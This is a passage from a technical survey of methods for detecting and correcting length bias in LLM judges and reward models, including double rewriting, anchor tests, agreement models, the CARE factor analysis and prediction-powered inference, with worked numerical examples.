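The researchers tested the design on lists of six true or false statements. They wrote each list twice, once tersely and once with a content-free clause added to every statement. Four open judges compared every pair in both orders, giving 20,880 verdicts over 24 pools of 30 answers. The researchers analysed these verdicts twice, first with a separate quality for each version of a list and then with a shared quality for both versions. They repeated this for pools of other sizes. The table gives the range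 in fit, in nats, as c moves up to 1 unit either side of its estimate.

| Lists in the pool, each written at two lengths | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate quality for each version | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shared quality | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

The design seems to add an assumption, although the paper describes it as restoring identification without one. Both rows use the same verdicts and differ only in the constraint that the two versions are equally good. In this experiment the constraint holds by construction, because quality is the number of true statements minus the number of false ones, and an empty clause changes neither. In a developer's data it would be the neutral-edit assumption again. That is still better than the assumption it replaces, that quality and elaboration are unrelated across all the answers, because someone can read an edit and judge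 whether it added anything.

The result also requires the judge to give about the same credit for elaboration whatever the content, because one coefficient covers every list. A Bayesian estimate of c still depends somewhat on the prior. With 40 lists, a weak prior on quality moved the estimate by 0.09 on average from the data-only value, and a strong prior moved it by 0.66. The larger shift would matter for most judges, whose coefficients the paper puts between −1 and +1.8, but it is ordinary shrinkage and decreases with more data.

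### Whether the edit is neutral for users

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) formalize the question in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They call an edit construct-preserving if the correct verdict stays the same and construct-changing if it doesn't. The construct is the quality the judge is supposed to assess, so the same edit can fall in either class. A change of tone preserves the construct when the judge is assessing accuracy, but not when it is assessing tone. An edit's class also has little to do with its size. Rewriting a whole paragraph may preserve the construct, while changing "some cases" to "all cases" may not.

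They argue that nobody can tell from the text alone whether an edit is harmless or should change the verdict, and that letting a model decide is circular because the experiment then tests one model's judgment against another's. They therefore used human annotators. In their tests, seven LLM judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. At settings where the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of harmless edits, they changed their verdicts on only 31.9% of the edits that should have made a difference. A language model asked to confirm that padding is neutral could well miss an added claim.

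The sample edit in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily lengthening an answer can also add useful information. The original answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The "verbose" version also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions resistance training and cortisol. Its prose is worse, but it would be more useful to someone who wanted to know how much to exercise.

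Bharadwaj and colleagues had people judge 100 pairs for each feature they studied, including length, and took the majority of three judgments per pair. Reward models and LLM judges preferred the verbose version 60.1% of the time. The bias is the gap between that rate and the human rate, so it would be about 10 points if people had no preference, 5 if they chose the verbose version 55% of the time, and 20 if they chose it 40% of the time. The human rate comes from only 100 pairs, so its margin of error is about 10 points. The study found that LLM judges differed from people more on length and vagueness than on the other features, which suggests that these judges do over-reward verbosity.

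A check like this uses human labels, but fewer than one might expect. The labels are about a type of edit, so the developer could reuse them for every judge she tests on the same pairs.

### Rewriting both versions

Rewriting changes more than length. A language model asked to lengthen an answer also tends to fix its spelling, tidy its layout and smooth its prose, and a judge may reward any of these. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a correction for tests of reward models. Instead of comparing the original short answer with a long rewrite, they have the language model rewrite the long version back to a short one, and compare the two rewrites. If R is the reward model's score, x the prompt and y the original short answer, the estimated effect of length is the average of

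$$R\big(x, \mathrm{long}(y)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{short}(\mathrm{long}(y))\big).$$

Both texts have been through the rewriter, so both have clean spelling. For answers that start out long, the procedure runs in the opposite direction.

Reber and colleagues prove that this gives the right answer on average under two conditions. The side effects of rewriting must follow the same distribution whether the rewriter is lengthening or shortening. They must also add to the score independently of length, so that a corrected typo is worth as much in a long answer as in a short one. The average contribution of the side effects is then the same in both terms and cancels in the subtraction.

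They tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote one of these to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with this single rewrite would therefore give the vowel an effect of −2 points. After a second rewrite restored the vowel, the score was still −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly gave an effect of zero. Across the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as they added more typos, while the estimates from single rewrites and from the unedited reviews became steadily worse.

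For length, double rewriting gives smaller effects than simply comparing long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that the length bias of reward models may be largely an artefact of these simple comparisons. In one of their examples, an answer about solid-state drives scored 0.134 as written, 0.174 when lengthened and 0.163 when shortened again. The gain from length is 0.040 with one rewrite and 0.010 with two. Across the eight randomly chosen examples they print from this dataset, the average gain falls from 0.019 with one rewrite to 0.002 with two.

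Length is a hard case for the method because lengthening an answer tends to add details and shortening it tends to remove them. If the second rewrite removes the details that the first one added, the two texts differ in content as well as length, and the side effects don't cancel. If it keeps them, the texts match better in content but may hardly differ in length. The shortened answer about solid-state drives still explained points that the original had only listed, so part of the fall from 0.040 to 0.010 may reflect a smaller difference in length. Anyone using the method should report the difference in length between the two rewrites. Double rewriting handles spelling and polish well, but someone still has to check for added content.

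The method is at least cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. It also extends to pairwise verdicts, and Bharadwaj and colleagues used it to build the pairs they showed to LLM judges and people.

### Training on edited pairs

A developer could also use edited pairs to train the length bias out of a model that scores answers. Kim and colleagues did this for reward models. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one. GPT-4o-mini then wrote versions with the same content at another length, and versions with different content at about the same length. They classed a pair as length-biased if changing only the length reversed the reward model's preference in more than half of the trials, which happened for 47% of the pairs. The figure doesn't apply to preference data in general, because they had selected pairs in which length might have determined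 which answer was preferred.

For the biased pairs, they added training examples that favoured whichever answer the reward model scored higher once the lengths were equal. This assumes that the reward model is right at equal length, much as length control assumes that a judge is. They used a classifier to check whether the edits had preserved the content. It passed more than 99% of the same-content versions, which could mean that the edits preserved the content very well or that the classifier missed changes.

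The training removed the reward model's preference for length but did not clearly make it a good judge. On pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, which is about chance. Its average accuracy on RewardBench, a general test for reward models, rose from 49% to 51%. More encouragingly, a chatbot trained with the new reward model gave answers about half as long as those of one trained with the old model, and its raw win rate on AlpacaEval was 33%, compared with 28%.

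Bharadwaj and colleagues used a safer kind of training example. They took human-labeled pairs, made the rejected answer more verbose, and kept the label, reasoning that padding shouldn't turn a worse answer into a better one. Disagreement with people on length fell by 3.4 percentage points. But the models had not been over-rewarding flattery to begin with, and training against it raised disagreement with people from 40.6% to 44.4%. Since correcting for a bias that isn't there can do harm, it helps to test for the bias first.

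### Checking a correction with a few trusted labels

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proposes such a test. The user collects a small number of trusted verdicts, called anchors, from people or a strong judge, and applies the correction only if the corrected verdicts agree with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected ones do. The user makes this decision separately for each judge, feature (such as elaboration) and type of task.

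The researchers ran the test 6,000 times for each number of anchors, with five judges. Some pools contained empty elaboration, so the correction helped, while in others longer answers really were better, so it did harm. The last row gives the share of the five best answers found in the pools where the correction helps. That share was 61% without correction and 85% with the correction always on.

| Anchors | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
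|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction applied where it helps | 22% | 34% | 49% | 59% | 51% |
| Correction applied where it harms, out of 6,000 decisions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the five best answers found | 67% | 70% | 73% | 76% | 74% |

The test rarely approves a harmful correction. It made no such errors in 60 pools, and the paper's upper limit for the error rate is 6% of pools with ten or more anchors. Because the test is so cautious, it often rejects a correction that would have helped, in 41% of cases even with 40 anchors. The researchers may also have used a stricter rule than the one they state. With only five anchors, the corrected and uncorrected verdicts should often tie, and under the stated rule a tie counts in favour of the correction.

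Forty anchors from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's own comparisons for one pool. If the same anchors are used for 100 pools of the same type, they add about 10% to the cost. But if the strong judge also favours elaboration, the test will tend to reject a correction that users would benefit from. Human anchors avoid that problem but cost more.

Forty human labels are too few for the developer to measure directly whether θ is 48% or 56%, because a win rate from 40 votes has a margin of error of about 15 points. She can learn more by labelling only pairs on which the corrected and uncorrected verdicts differ, since the other pairs can't favour one over the other. If the correction switches 8 verdicts in every 100 from B to A, a random sample of 40 pairs will contain about three switched pairs, so she could instead have people label 40 of those. If they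 chose A on 30, the correction would be an improvement on those pairs. If they chose B on 30, B's extra words were probably useful to users, and she should keep the judge's original verdicts.

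## Assumptions about the judges that would replace labels

Editing answers and collecting anchors both take some human checking. Other methods try to avoid it by assuming that a judge errs at the same rates on every model, that several judges err independently, or that statistics can separate the judges' shared errors from real quality. If any of these assumptions holds for judges that favor long answers, a developer can learn about the true preference rate, θ, from verdicts alone.

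### The same error rates on every model

Collecting the terms in Fiedler's relation between the judged win rate and θ gives

$$p = \theta J + 1 - q_0, \qquad J = q_1 + q_0 - 1.$$

J is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information. Constancy is the assumption that q1 and q0 are the same for every model the judge assesses.

Suppose the developer tries two new versions, B and C, each against the old model A. Under constancy, J and q0 are the same in both comparisons. J then simply scales the true difference, as with Schultzberg's pass/fail judge:

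$$p_B - p_C = J(\theta_B - \theta_C).$$

If J is positive, the version with the higher judged win rate is truly better. This holds even if the developer doesn't know J and the judge is quite poor.

In the running example, q1 is 92.7% and q0 is 77.9%, so J is 0.706. If C lengthens answers as much as B does and the judge errs on it at the same rates, a judged win rate of 60% for C means a θ of about 54%. B has a judged win rate of 56% and a θ of 48%, so the judge correctly ranks C above B. But she can't tell from this ranking whether either version beats A. At these error rates, a version exactly as good as A would have a judged win rate of 57.4%, and she needs q1 and q0 to calculate that break-even point.

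The ranking can also be wrong when versions differ in length. Suppose version D's answers are as long as A's, so length doesn't bias the judge, and it picks the better answer 85% of the time whichever model wrote it. If D's θ is 52%, its judged win rate is 51.4%. B's judged win rate is 56%, so the judge ranks B above D, although D's θ is 4 points higher.

Constancy and this kind of length bias can't both hold. If the judge compares A with a second set of A's own answers, in random order, p and θ must both be 50%, so by the equation q1 and q0 must be equal. In the comparison with B, q1 and q0 are almost 15 points apart, so the judge's error rates must have changed when the answers got longer.

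### Two score levels and three

In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) study what the constancy assumption can achieve when judges score answers one at a time. They assume unlimited data, so the judges' unknown error rates are the only obstacle to ranking the models by average true score.

With two levels, such as pass and fail, one judge is enough to rank models correctly if its error rates are the same for every model and it passes good answers more often than bad ones. The judge's pass rate would be lowest for a model whose answers were all bad and highest for one whose answers were all good. Between these two rates, a model's pass rate rises linearly with its share of good answers. The ranking is therefore correct even though the lowest and highest rates are unknown.

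A weaker assumption, moderate constancy, allows a judge to treat its own answers differently but makes no exception for length. Rankings are still identifiable with at least two judges and four models, because two models that aren't judges can serve as reference points. Suppose judge 2 passes the reference models 40% and 60% of the time and passes judge 1's answers 55% of the time. Judge 1 is then three-quarters of the way from the weaker reference model to the stronger. If judge 1 passes the same reference models 50% and 80% of the time and judge 2's answers 65% of the time, judge 2 is halfway between them. Judge 1 is therefore the better model, and the comparison doesn't use either judge's scores for its own answers.

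With three or more levels, constancy no longer guarantees a correct ranking. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 3. It gives model X scores of 1, 2 and 3 in 40%, 20% and 40% of cases, and model Y in 20%, 60% and 20%, so both average 2. Suppose also that the judge always scores truly bad and truly good answers correctly, but gives middling answers the correct score of 2 only 70% of the time.

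| How the judge scores the other 30% of middling answers | True average of X | True average of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a third of them, 3 for two-thirds | 1.97 | 1.91 |
| 1 for two-thirds of them, 3 for a third | 2.03 | 2.09 |

Both rows produce the same observed scores, and in both the judge treats the two models alike, but the models' order reverses. Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem in general. Vossler and colleagues see this as a formal basis for the folk wisdom that LLM judges do better with two levels.

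They also work out when a pass/fail judge whose error rates vary between models will still rank them correctly, whatever their true pass rates. The judge must pass the better model's good answers at least as often as the worse model's good answers, and the better model's bad answers at least as often as the worse model's bad answers. It must also pass the better model's good answers more often than the worse model's bad ones. A judge that is lenient towards long answers can meet these conditions if the wordier model is better, but the developer doesn't yet know whether it is.

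### How much real rankings depend on constancy

A ranking may survive some departure from constancy if the models are far enough apart. Vossler and colleagues built a Bayesian model to test how rankings change as they let the judges' treatment of different models vary more. On three of five benchmarks (GPQA, MT-Bench and SummEval), the correlation with the original rankings stayed above 0.95. It fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and to 0.77 on MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Judges marked the MMLU Pro answers as correct or incorrect, with an option to abstain, so a two-level scale gives little protection when constancy is in doubt.

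The stable cases are less reassuring than they look for a developer comparing a model with its slightly altered successor. On MT-Bench, the models ranged from Alpaca 13B to GPT-4, and only a very inconsistent judge would confuse models that different. The developer's two models usually have scores that are close together, as the models on Omni-MATH did.

Allowing for uncertainty about the judges made the intervals for the models' ranks more reliable. On MMLU Pro, 95% intervals from ordinary resampling contained the true rank for only 47% of models, while the Bayesian intervals contained it for all of them. On Omni-MATH the figures were 37% and 74%, so even the wider Bayesian intervals were too narrow. A method that used reference labels on 5% of the questions reached 90% there. The Omni-MATH figures are less certain because the ranks treated as true came from LLM judges that had seen a reference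 solution.

The Bayesian results also depend on a prior that assumes judges tend to give better answers higher scores. When Vossler and colleagues tried a prior without that assumption on MMLU Pro, the estimated ranking was nearly reversed, with a correlation of −0.89 with the true ranking, because a solution with good and bad swapped fitted the scores equally well.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

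In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate several observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes the version for LLM judges. Each judge has its own error rates, and the judges' verdicts are independent once one knows which answer is truly better. If T is the truth about a pair and v₁, v₂ and v₃ are three judges' verdicts, the assumption is

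$$P(v_1,v_2,v_3 \mid T) = P(v_1\mid T)\,P(v_2\mid T)\,P(v_3\mid T).$$

In the simplest case, judge i is right with probability aᵢ whichever answer is better. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement, Aᵢⱼ, satisfies

$$2A_{ij}-1 = (2a_i-1)(2a_j-1).$$

Three judges give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. For the first judge, the solution is

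$$(2a_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}.$$

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64. Taking the positive square root gives 2a₁ − 1 = 0.8, so judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3. Taking the negative roots instead would mean that all three judges are usually wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority vote.

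The full model gives each judge its own q1 and q0, so with three judges it has seven unknowns, including θ. Three verdicts can form eight patterns, and because the pattern frequencies add up to one, only seven are independent. If each judge does better than chance, these seven frequencies determine all seven unknowns, again except for the swap of good and bad. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the right verdict on each pair from the current error rates and re-estimating the error rates from those verdicts.

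This would give the developer θ itself without labels or constancy, even if the judges are biased. Suppose three judges all have the error rates from her example, and each wrongly prefers B's long answers on its own random selection of prompts. The model would then correctly estimate θ at 48%, although each judge's own estimate is 56%.

Problems arise when the judges are wrong about the same prompts. If all three prefer a long but worse answer, they probably all favor whatever its extra words contain. In the extreme case, they make the same mistakes and give identical verdicts on every pair. Dawid and Skene's model then treats all three as perfect and estimates θ at 56%, because it can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about length.

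Suppose the three judges in the earlier example ignored quality and picked the longer answer 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, independently of one another. Their rates of agreement would still be 74%, 66% and 62%, so the model would still estimate accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. But these would be accuracies at picking the longer answer, and the model's estimate of θ would be the share of prompts on which B's answer is longer.

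### How often judges make the same mistake

Judges' errors overlap even when the judges come from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. The nine judges provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. On one dataset of 1,000 items, all nine were wrong on 51, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

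When the nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would be expected to be right 99.99% of the time. The panel was right on 72% of items, about the same as its best member, while independent judges would have reached about 94%. Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of gaps like this one, even when given the correct answers. Kohli concludes that the problem is the correlation between votes, not the method of combining them. The task had little to do with length, so a shared bias toward long answers would add to the shared error.

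Stronger judges have the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. The judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using judges from several providers hardly helped, since errors were about as correlated between providers as within one. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, which would count against all three judges.

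A correlation of that size would make the agreement formula seriously overestimate accuracy. If three judges are each right 92% of the time and their errors are correlated at 0.56, any two of them agree on about 93.5% of pairs. The formula then gives an estimated accuracy of nearly 97%, which implies less than half their actual error rate.

Mixing strong and weak judges makes their errors less correlated. In the same study, the errors of frontier judges and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the independent evidence, from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok by themselves. Judges with varied errors may also still share a length bias.

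Another response is to model the dependence. Most extensions of Dawid and Skene's model account for factors such as item difficulty but still assume that judges are independent once those factors are known, according to *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026). The paper instead uses an Ising model, which can link judges directly, for instance because they share a prompt or a way of failing.

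### Separating quality from a shared bias

In *CARE* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Zhao, Shin and colleagues try to model the bias that judges share. They assume that judges' scores reflect a hidden quality factor, Q, and one or more hidden confounders, C, such as length. They try to identify these factors from the pattern of scores, then estimate each answer's quality from Q alone.

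The method begins with the precision matrix, the inverse of the matrix of covariances between judges. An entry of zero means that two judges' scores are unrelated once one knows all the other judges' scores. Hidden factors disturb this pattern by linking nearly all the judges, but they do so in a regular way, because a few factors account for all those links. So the precision matrix has the form

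$$\Theta = S - L,$$

where S is sparse, with few links between individual judges, and L has low rank, meaning that a few factors generate it. (Θ here is a matrix and has nothing to do with the true preference rate.) The algorithm chooses the S and L that best reproduce the observed matrix, with a penalty for each extra link and each extra factor.

CARE-SVD, a variant for continuous scores, takes the eigenvectors of L as the factors. Each factor lists how strongly the judges respond to one hidden influence. Without further assumptions, L does not determine the factors uniquely, because two mixtures of quality and length can reproduce it just as well as quality and length themselves. Zhao and colleagues therefore assume that the hidden factors are independent and differ in strength, and that the judges' responses to them are orthogonal. Under these assumptions, the estimated factors approach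 the true ones as the data grows, up to sign and permutation. This means that a factor may come out reversed, with bad answers scoring high, and that the method does not identify which factor is quality.

The other variant, CARE-Tensor, is meant for yes/no verdicts and preferences. With one confounder, there are four types of answer, such as good and long or bad and short. The algorithm uses S to divide the judges into three groups with no direct links between them, then averages the products of the groups' scores over all answers. This gives a three-dimensional table of numbers, or tensor, of the form

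$$T = \sum_{q,c} \pi_{qc}\; \mu^{(1)}_{qc} \otimes \mu^{(2)}_{qc} \otimes \mu^{(3)}_{qc},$$

where π is the share of answers of each type and each μ is one group's average scores for that type. Under the paper's conditions, only one set of four components fits the table, so mixtures are no longer a problem. The judges can share a taste for length, provided the three groups are independent once both quality and length are known. But the components still have no names.

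### What CARE achieved on twelve benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with panels of 11 to 20 small judges, none larger than 14 billion parameters. CARE-SVD had the lowest average error on all six datasets with numerical scores. On UltraFeedback, its error was 0.623, compared with 0.686 for simple averaging. The other six datasets required a choice between two options, and the table gives the share of choices that matched the reference labels.

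| Dataset | Majority vote | Averaging | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.517 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.580 | 0.564 |
| CivilComments | 0.691 | 0.690 | 0.735 | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| PKU-Better | 0.701 | 0.726 | 0.551 | 0.691 | 0.779 |
| PKU-Safer | 0.698 | 0.717 | 0.548 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
| SHP | 0.626 | 0.634 | 0.612 | 0.543 | 0.695 |
| Summarize | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.814 |

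One of the two variants did best on five of the six datasets, including against some baselines not in the table. On PKU-Safer, an older method called MACE was slightly ahead, at 0.735. CARE-SVD did worse than a plain majority vote on both PKU datasets and on SHP, where it was barely better than guessing. Dawid and Skene's method scored about 15 points below the majority vote on the PKU datasets, which fits the idea that correlated errors can mislead it badly.

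A developer without labels would have trouble knowing which variant to trust. CARE-Tensor is intended for preferences, but CARE-SVD did better on Chatbot Arena, the dataset most like her own. On that dataset, CARE-Tensor beat averaging by 1.3 points, with a standard deviation of the same size. Even at the best result, 0.580, the verdict differs from the human vote in 42 cases out of 100, which is more than enough to hide an 8-point bias.

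These results also relied on labels. Zhao and colleagues set aside 15% of the data and used it to pick the best-performing settings for the method. They sampled 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, so 15% would be 750 human votes.

### Which factor is quality

By default, CARE treats the strongest recovered factor as quality, assuming that quality causes most of the variation that judges share, while confounders are weaker or affect only some judges. Zhao and colleagues tested this choice on their scoring datasets and found that, wherever CARE recovered several factors, the strongest gave the smallest error against the reference scores. However, the test needed reference scores, and its result applies only to those datasets.

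The default fails when length is the stronger influence. Suppose four judges each load 0.5 on quality, so an answer one standard deviation better raises their scores by 0.5. Two judges reward long answers, with a loading of +0.8 on length, and the other two penalise them, with a loading of −0.8. The loadings are orthogonal, as CARE-SVD requires, because the products of each judge's two loadings sum to zero. The strength of a factor is the sum of its squared loadings, which is 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 for quality and 4 × 0.64 = 2.56 for length. CARE-SVD would therefore separate the two factors perfectly but label the length factor as quality. Averaging the four judges' scores would cancel the length bias and leave only quality.

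If all four judges load +0.8 on length, which is closer to what the developer fears, orthogonality fails because the products of the quality and length loadings are all positive and can't add up to zero. The proof allows small departures from orthogonality, but here the two sets of loadings point in exactly the same direction. CARE-SVD would find one shared factor, 0.5 times quality plus 0.8 times length, which rewards an extra standard deviation of length more than an extra standard deviation of quality.

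CARE-Tensor could do better if the judges' loadings varied enough around those averages for it to identify the four types of answer. But it too relies on the strongest factor, scoring each type along that factor and labeling the top two as good. If being good adds about 0.5 to a score and being long adds about 0.8, the types' scores are as follows.

| Type of answer | Average score above a bad, short answer | CARE-Tensor's label |
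|---|---|---|
| Good and long | 1.3 | Good |
| Bad and long | 0.8 | Good |
| Good and short | 0.5 | Bad |
| Bad and short | 0 | Bad |

Both long types get the label "good", although the tensor step itself worked correctly.

A simulation in the paper has the same weakness. Most of the simulated scores depended only on a confounder unrelated to quality. As the confounder grew stronger, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell towards chance. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but Zhao and colleagues had given it the correct grouping of judges and used a small labelled sample to identify which components were good.

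An experiment on FeedbackQA, a set of questions and answers with human ratings, is more encouraging about length. The panel had ten LLM judges, two human annotators and two simple programs that responded to length or keywords. CARE-SVD found a second factor dominated by one of the programs, with a loading of 0.74, and by the small model Gemma 3 1B, with 0.60. The human annotators and most of the other judges had loadings near zero. These conditions favour the method, because only a few judges respond to length and quality is the stronger factor. But the annotators loaded only 0.34 on the factor that CARE treated as quality, while Mistral 7B loaded 0.80. That factor may partly reflect what the language models have in common, although noise in individual human ratings could also lower the annotators' loadings.

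Zhao and colleagues recognise that the strongest factor may not be quality, and offer two other ways to choose a factor. The first is to prefer one on which competent judges all load about equally. This would rule out a bias confined to one or two judges, but not a preference for length that every judge shares. The second is to use a small anchor set of human-rated answers to pick the factor that agrees best with the ratings. Choosing between a few candidates takes far fewer ratings than estimating θ directly. With 30 rated answers, the correlation between a factor and the ratings has a standard error of at most about 0.18, so a factor that tracked quality closely would usually be distinguishable from one that tracked only length.

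An anchor set can only help choose among the factors that CARE has recovered. If every judge favors longer answers and the main factor is a blend of quality and length, that factor will match the human ratings most closely, and its scores will still be biased toward longer answers.

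## Correcting the judge with a sample of human labels

A small anchor set can only help choose among recovered factors, but a larger random sample of human verdicts can correct the judged win rate. The sample measures how far the judge's verdicts are from people's on average, so the developer can adjust for the difference without knowing how much of it comes from length.

She first runs the judge on all her pairs. She then draws some of those pairs at random and asks people which answer is better, without telling them which model wrote each one. These pairs, which have both human and judge verdicts, form the calibration set.

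These labels distinguish between the two scenarios in which the judge gives identical verdicts, preferring B on 56% of prompts. People will also choose B on about 56% of the sampled pairs if the extra length helps users, but on about 48% if the judge merely over-rewards length.

### Two corrections that don't depend on the cause

So far the example has mostly used a judge that agrees with people on 85% of pairs. Judges do worse when two models are closely matched, so suppose instead that the judge picks B on 82% of the prompts where B is truly better (q1) and picks A on 68% of the prompts where A is truly better (q0). It then agrees with people on 75% of pairs. The win rates p and θ are still 56% and 48%.

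The Rogan–Gladen correction dates from 1978 and comes from medical statistics, where it estimates how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It solves the earlier relation between the two win rates, $p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$, for θ:

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1} = \frac{0.56+0.68-1}{0.82+0.68-1} = \frac{0.24}{0.50} = 48\%.$$

The developer gets p from all the judged pairs. She estimates q1 from the calibration pairs where people preferred B, and q0 from those where they preferred A.

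Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, doesn't need the error rates. Let V be 1 if the judge picks B and 0 if it picks A, and let H be the same for the human label. Over all prompts, V averages p and H averages θ, so

$$\theta = p - E[V-H].$$

The last term is the average gap between judge and human, which she can measure on the calibration set. If the judge picks B on 224 of 400 labelled pairs and people pick B on 192, the gap is 32 out of 400, or 8 percentage points. Subtracting that from 56% gives 48%.

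A real sample wouldn't match the averages so neatly. Suppose the judge picks B on 58% of the 400 pairs and people pick it on 49%. Plain PPI then gives 56 − (58 − 49), or 47%. This equals the human figure of 49% minus 2 points, because the judge happened to pick B 2 points more often in the sample than in the full set of pairs.

Taking off the full 2 points is too much, since the judge's verdict is only a rough guide to the human one. People prefer B on 70% of the pairs where the judge picks B, but also on 20% of the pairs where it picks A. A sample with 2 points too many judge wins will therefore have only about 1 point too many human wins. PPI++, the tuned form of PPI, allows for this with a multiplier λ:

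$$\hat\theta = \bar H + \lambda\,(\hat p - \bar V),$$

where the bars mark averages over the calibration set. With λ at 0 the formula ignores the judge, and with λ at 1 it is plain PPI. For a very large judged set, the best value is the covariance of H and V divided by the variance of V, which is 0.51 here. The estimate is then 49 − 0.51 × 2, or 48.0%. Any fixed λ gives the right answer on average, and the choice affects only the random error.

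None of these formulas has a term for length. The error rates and the average gap cover every kind of mistake the judge makes, including those caused by length, headings or a confident tone. The raters also see B's answers at the length users would receive, so their labels reflect the value of the extra words. Length control has to assume that value. The correction doesn't show the developer why the judge was wrong.

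### How much random error each correction leaves

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each of these estimates. The table applies its formulas to the example, assuming the developer has judged so many pairs that she knows p almost exactly. The variance of each estimate is the variance per label divided by the number of labels.

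| Method | Variance per label | 95% margin with 400 labels | Labels for a margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.250 | ±4.9 points | 2,400 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.736 | ±8.4 points | 7,070 |
| Plain PPI | 0.246 | ±4.9 points | 2,370 |
| PPI++ | 0.186 | ±4.2 points | 1,790 |

With PPI++, 400 human labels give an estimate about as precise as 536 labels would without the judge. Plain PPI removes the bias but gives the judge's noisy verdicts full weight, so its estimate is hardly more precise than one from the labels alone.

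Rogan–Gladen does much worse than ignoring the judge. Its denominator is Youden's J, which is 0.5 here, so the division doubles any error in the numerator. With 400 labels, people will prefer A on about 208 pairs, which gives the estimate of q0 a standard error of about 3 points. If she estimates q0 at 65% instead of 68%, the corrected win rate falls from 48% to 44.7%. The formula also doesn't use the share of calibration pairs on which people preferred B, which is direct evidence about θ. Chen and colleagues show that maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the values of θ, q1 and q0 that make all the data most probable, does use that share and is as precise as PPI++ in large samples.

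Lee and colleagues still recommend Rogan–Gladen because it stays correct when B wins more or less often in the new data than in the calibration set, provided that q1 and q0 stay the same. This matters mainly when reusing a calibration set on another model. They also work out when their correction beats human labels alone. If q1 and q0 are equal, both must be at least 85.4%, and at that minimum the correction helps only if θ is 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough.

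They recover some precision by choosing how many calibration pairs of each kind to collect. For an accurate judge, the best ratio of pairs where people prefer A to pairs where they prefer B is about

$$\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}.$$

In the example this is 1.05, so an even split is nearly optimal. The developer would also have trouble following the rule, because she can't tell which kind a pair is until she has paid for its label.

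PPI++ doesn't have the same threshold. If the judge is uninformative, λ moves towards zero and the estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone, so in large samples using the judge can't make it less precise than that. In a similar comparison, Fiedler finds that PPI++ degrades more gradually than Rogan–Gladen as J falls, but he advises treating any corrected estimate with more caution when J is low.

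Chen and colleagues tested the methods on real Chatbot Arena votes that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each pair of models had 414 to 494 votes, and a random tenth of them served as the calibration set. For some combinations of judge and models, the 90% interval from the uncorrected judge never contained the human win rate in 1,000 random splits. The PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be useful in practice. On the comparison with Qwen3-235B, both judges had an estimated J of only 0.14, so the Rogan–Gladen formula multiplied sampling errors by about seven.

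However, these judges may not have reduced the number of human labels needed. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone give a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the PPI++ intervals. The correction fixed the judge's bias, but with so few labels and such weak judges, the developer could have done as well by just counting the human votes.

### How many labels the developer needs

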